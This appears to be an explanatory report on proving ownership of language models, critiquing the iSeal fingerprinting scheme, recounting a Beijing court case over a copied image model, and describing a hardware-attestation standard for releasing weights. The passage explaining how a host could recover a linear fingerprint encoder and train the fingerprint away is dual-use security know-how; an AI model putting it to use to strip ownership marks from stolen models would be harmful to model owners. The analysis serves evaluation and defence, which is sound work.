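A long string of hexadecimal digits is easy to recognise, so a host could send every such string to another model with one line of code. This would inconvenience only the few customers who paste in raw computer data. Xiong and colleagues did not test any filter on incoming queries.

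The owner could replace each pair of hexadecimal digits with one of 256 ordinary words. The query would then get past a rule that looks for hexadecimal, but a perplexity filter should catch it because it would be a random list of words. Encoded text has to look random to hide its contents, so it will rarely look like a customer's question. To hide the contents in a query that resembles a customer's question, the owner would need a code whose output reads like normal sentences.

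### What a linear encoder gives away

Xiong and colleagues prove two properties of their encoder. Changing one part of the text affects the whole encoded string, and so does changing the key. They conclude that nobody can work out the code from a few examples. The proof assumes a linear encoder, meaning one that only multiplies and adds:

y = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x = Mx,

where x is the text as a list of numbers, W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers, and I leaves its input unchanged. They present this assumption as a simplification, but the encoder in their main experiments really is a two-layer linear network.

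A host can easily break a linear code once it has enough examples. Suppose the matrix M turns (1, 0) into (2, 1) and (0, 1) into (1, 3). These two examples reveal all four entries of M, so the host can then encode anything. If the lists contain d numbers, d linearly independent examples are enough. The host can collect these examples without waiting for a court to reveal them, because each encoded string arrives as a query and the stolen model outputs the text.

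The host may need only one example. The published formula reduces each layer's seed modulo 2³², which leaves about 4.3 billion possible seeds per layer, although there are about 10³⁸ possible keys. The host can calculate (I + W₁)x for every seed of the first layer, work backwards from y for every seed of the second, and look for a match. If the software follows the formula, this takes about 8.6 billion small calculations, which a company that can serve a language model can easily run. Longer seeds would prevent this search but not the solution by linear algebra.

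A host that recovers the encoder can produce as many queries as it likes and train the model to answer all of them differently. The experiments covered wrong guesses at the key and the unlearning of a single pair, but neither way of recovering the encoder.

The owner could use a more complicated encoder, but the code has to be simple enough for a language model to learn, and the host has a model that has already learned it. Encoders with convolution and attention layers also worked as fingerprints, though Xiong and colleagues did not try to break them. When they replaced the encoder with AES, a standard cipher, the model decoded at most 2% of the messages after the same amount of training.

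### If the judge or the authority leaks

iSeal assumes that the judge and the authority keep their secrets, and no experiment covers a leak by either. A careless judge could expose the encoder for one model. A break-in at the authority could expose the encoder of every registered model at once, and the owners could not replace a key that they had already trained into copies in circulation.

Planting several keys and giving each judge only one would limit the damage from a single dispute. To show that a later developer can't overwrite the first owner's claim, Xiong and colleagues added five more fingerprints to each of four models and could still detect the original. This is some evidence that fingerprints can coexist. The authority could also divide each key among several institutions so that no single one could reveal it. That would protect the key in storage, but somebody still has to build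 the encoder before the judge can use it.

### Inspecting the weights in court

Inspecting the weights uses up no secret queries, but both sides have to trust an expert with valuable files. Xiong and colleagues object that a dishonest claimant could sue simply to get a rival's weights. A court can reduce that risk by appointing an independent expert who reports only the results, and by asking for some evidence from the API first. An unrelated model with p = 0.01 would produce three matches out of 16 about once in 2,000 checks, so three matches might justify an inspection even if they were too few to decide the case.

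Courts in Beijing have decided a case on this kind of comparison. On 15 June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched an effect that turned users into manga characters. Seven weeks later, Yiruike added a similar effect to its photo app B612. According to the law firm Zhong Lun (2025), Douyin's developers had hired artists to draw manga versions of more than 50,000 photographs and trained a modified version of a known image model on the pairs.

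The courts relied on evidence that Yiruike had had the opportunity to copy the model and that the two effects shared a style, small details and even flaws, while other companies' apps produced clearly different pictures from the same photographs. They also relied on technical experts' comparison of the models themselves. The models were nearly identical in structure, convolution-layer data, resolution and activation functions, according to *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from a Beijing government-law office (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室).

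Yiruike said that an outside developer had made its model independently, but Yiruike could not produce adequate records of the training or tuning. According to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, the appeal court found it "highly probable" that Yiruike had directly used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model. Douyin had sought 5 million yuan in damages. Yiruike had to pay 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs.

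Douyin won under unfair competition law. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) dates the appeal ruling to 31 March 2025 and notes that copyright law did not protect the model. Zhong Lun thinks a trade-secret claim would have been risky, because Yiruike could have argued that it had lawfully reverse-engineered the app. *The Evolving China's Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition* (Xu, 2025) says the ruling established that the law can protect a model's structure and parameters.

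Similarity and opportunity were enough for the courts to make Yiruike explain where its model came from, without a planted fingerprint or a calculated false accusation rate. Yiruike had no good explanation. This approach could also work against a host that disguises its weights, since disguising them doesn't produce training records. But it puts a burden on honest developers who keep poor records, particularly when two companies start from the same public model. The Beijing casebook warns that courts should accept similarities that come from public techniques or lawful improvements.

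The case was also technically easier than a dispute over a hosted language model would be. The experts said a technician could extract and decrypt Douyin's model. But a host that offers only an API can give the expert a different model from the one it serves. To guard against this, the judge could record answers from the service before ordering the inspection, then check how probable those answers are under the submitted model. A poor fit would suggest that the host had submitted the wrong model, though altered answers could also cause a poor fit.

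### Releasing weights only to approved hardware

Hardware attestation can provide better evidence of what a computer is running. A processor with this feature can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a measurement of it, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released a standard built on this, the Weight Custody Manifest, for developers who deliver their models to customers' own machines. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, and Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describe how it works:

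1. The developer delivers the weights in encrypted form, with a signed manifest that identifies them and lists the approved serving software and the hardware evidence required.
2. The customer's serving software asks a key broker for the decryption key, and the broker replies with a challenge that is valid only once.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the challenge, the measurement of the software and a temporary public key. The policy can require evidence from the graphics processor as well.
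4. The broker checks the signatures, the measurement and whether anyone has revoked the approval. If everything fits, it encrypts the decryption key so that only this copy of the software can read it.
5. The software has to renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

This would have made a leak like Mistral's harder, because the early-access customer's staff would have had only an encrypted file. It also limits what a licensed host can do to defeat an ownership check. Software that suppresses confident tokens would have a different measurement, so the broker would not release the key to it. The host could still put a filter in front of the approved software, or change the answers after they leave it. To prevent that, the verifier would need an encrypted connection that ends inside the approved software.

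The manifest can't identify a copy that someone has already taken. A thief with readable weights can run them on any machine without contacting the broker. The broker's approval doesn't make software safe either, since a program with a function for exporting weights can still export them after it is approved. And if an attacker extracts a processor's signing key, which researchers have shown to be possible with physical access to some chips, the attacker can forge statements that look valid.

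The public demonstration tests the rules but not the hardware. It runs the broker and the serving software as one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The broker released the key for the approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. The 91 accompanying checks also passed, but they use synthetic certificates and do not verify graphics processors. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.
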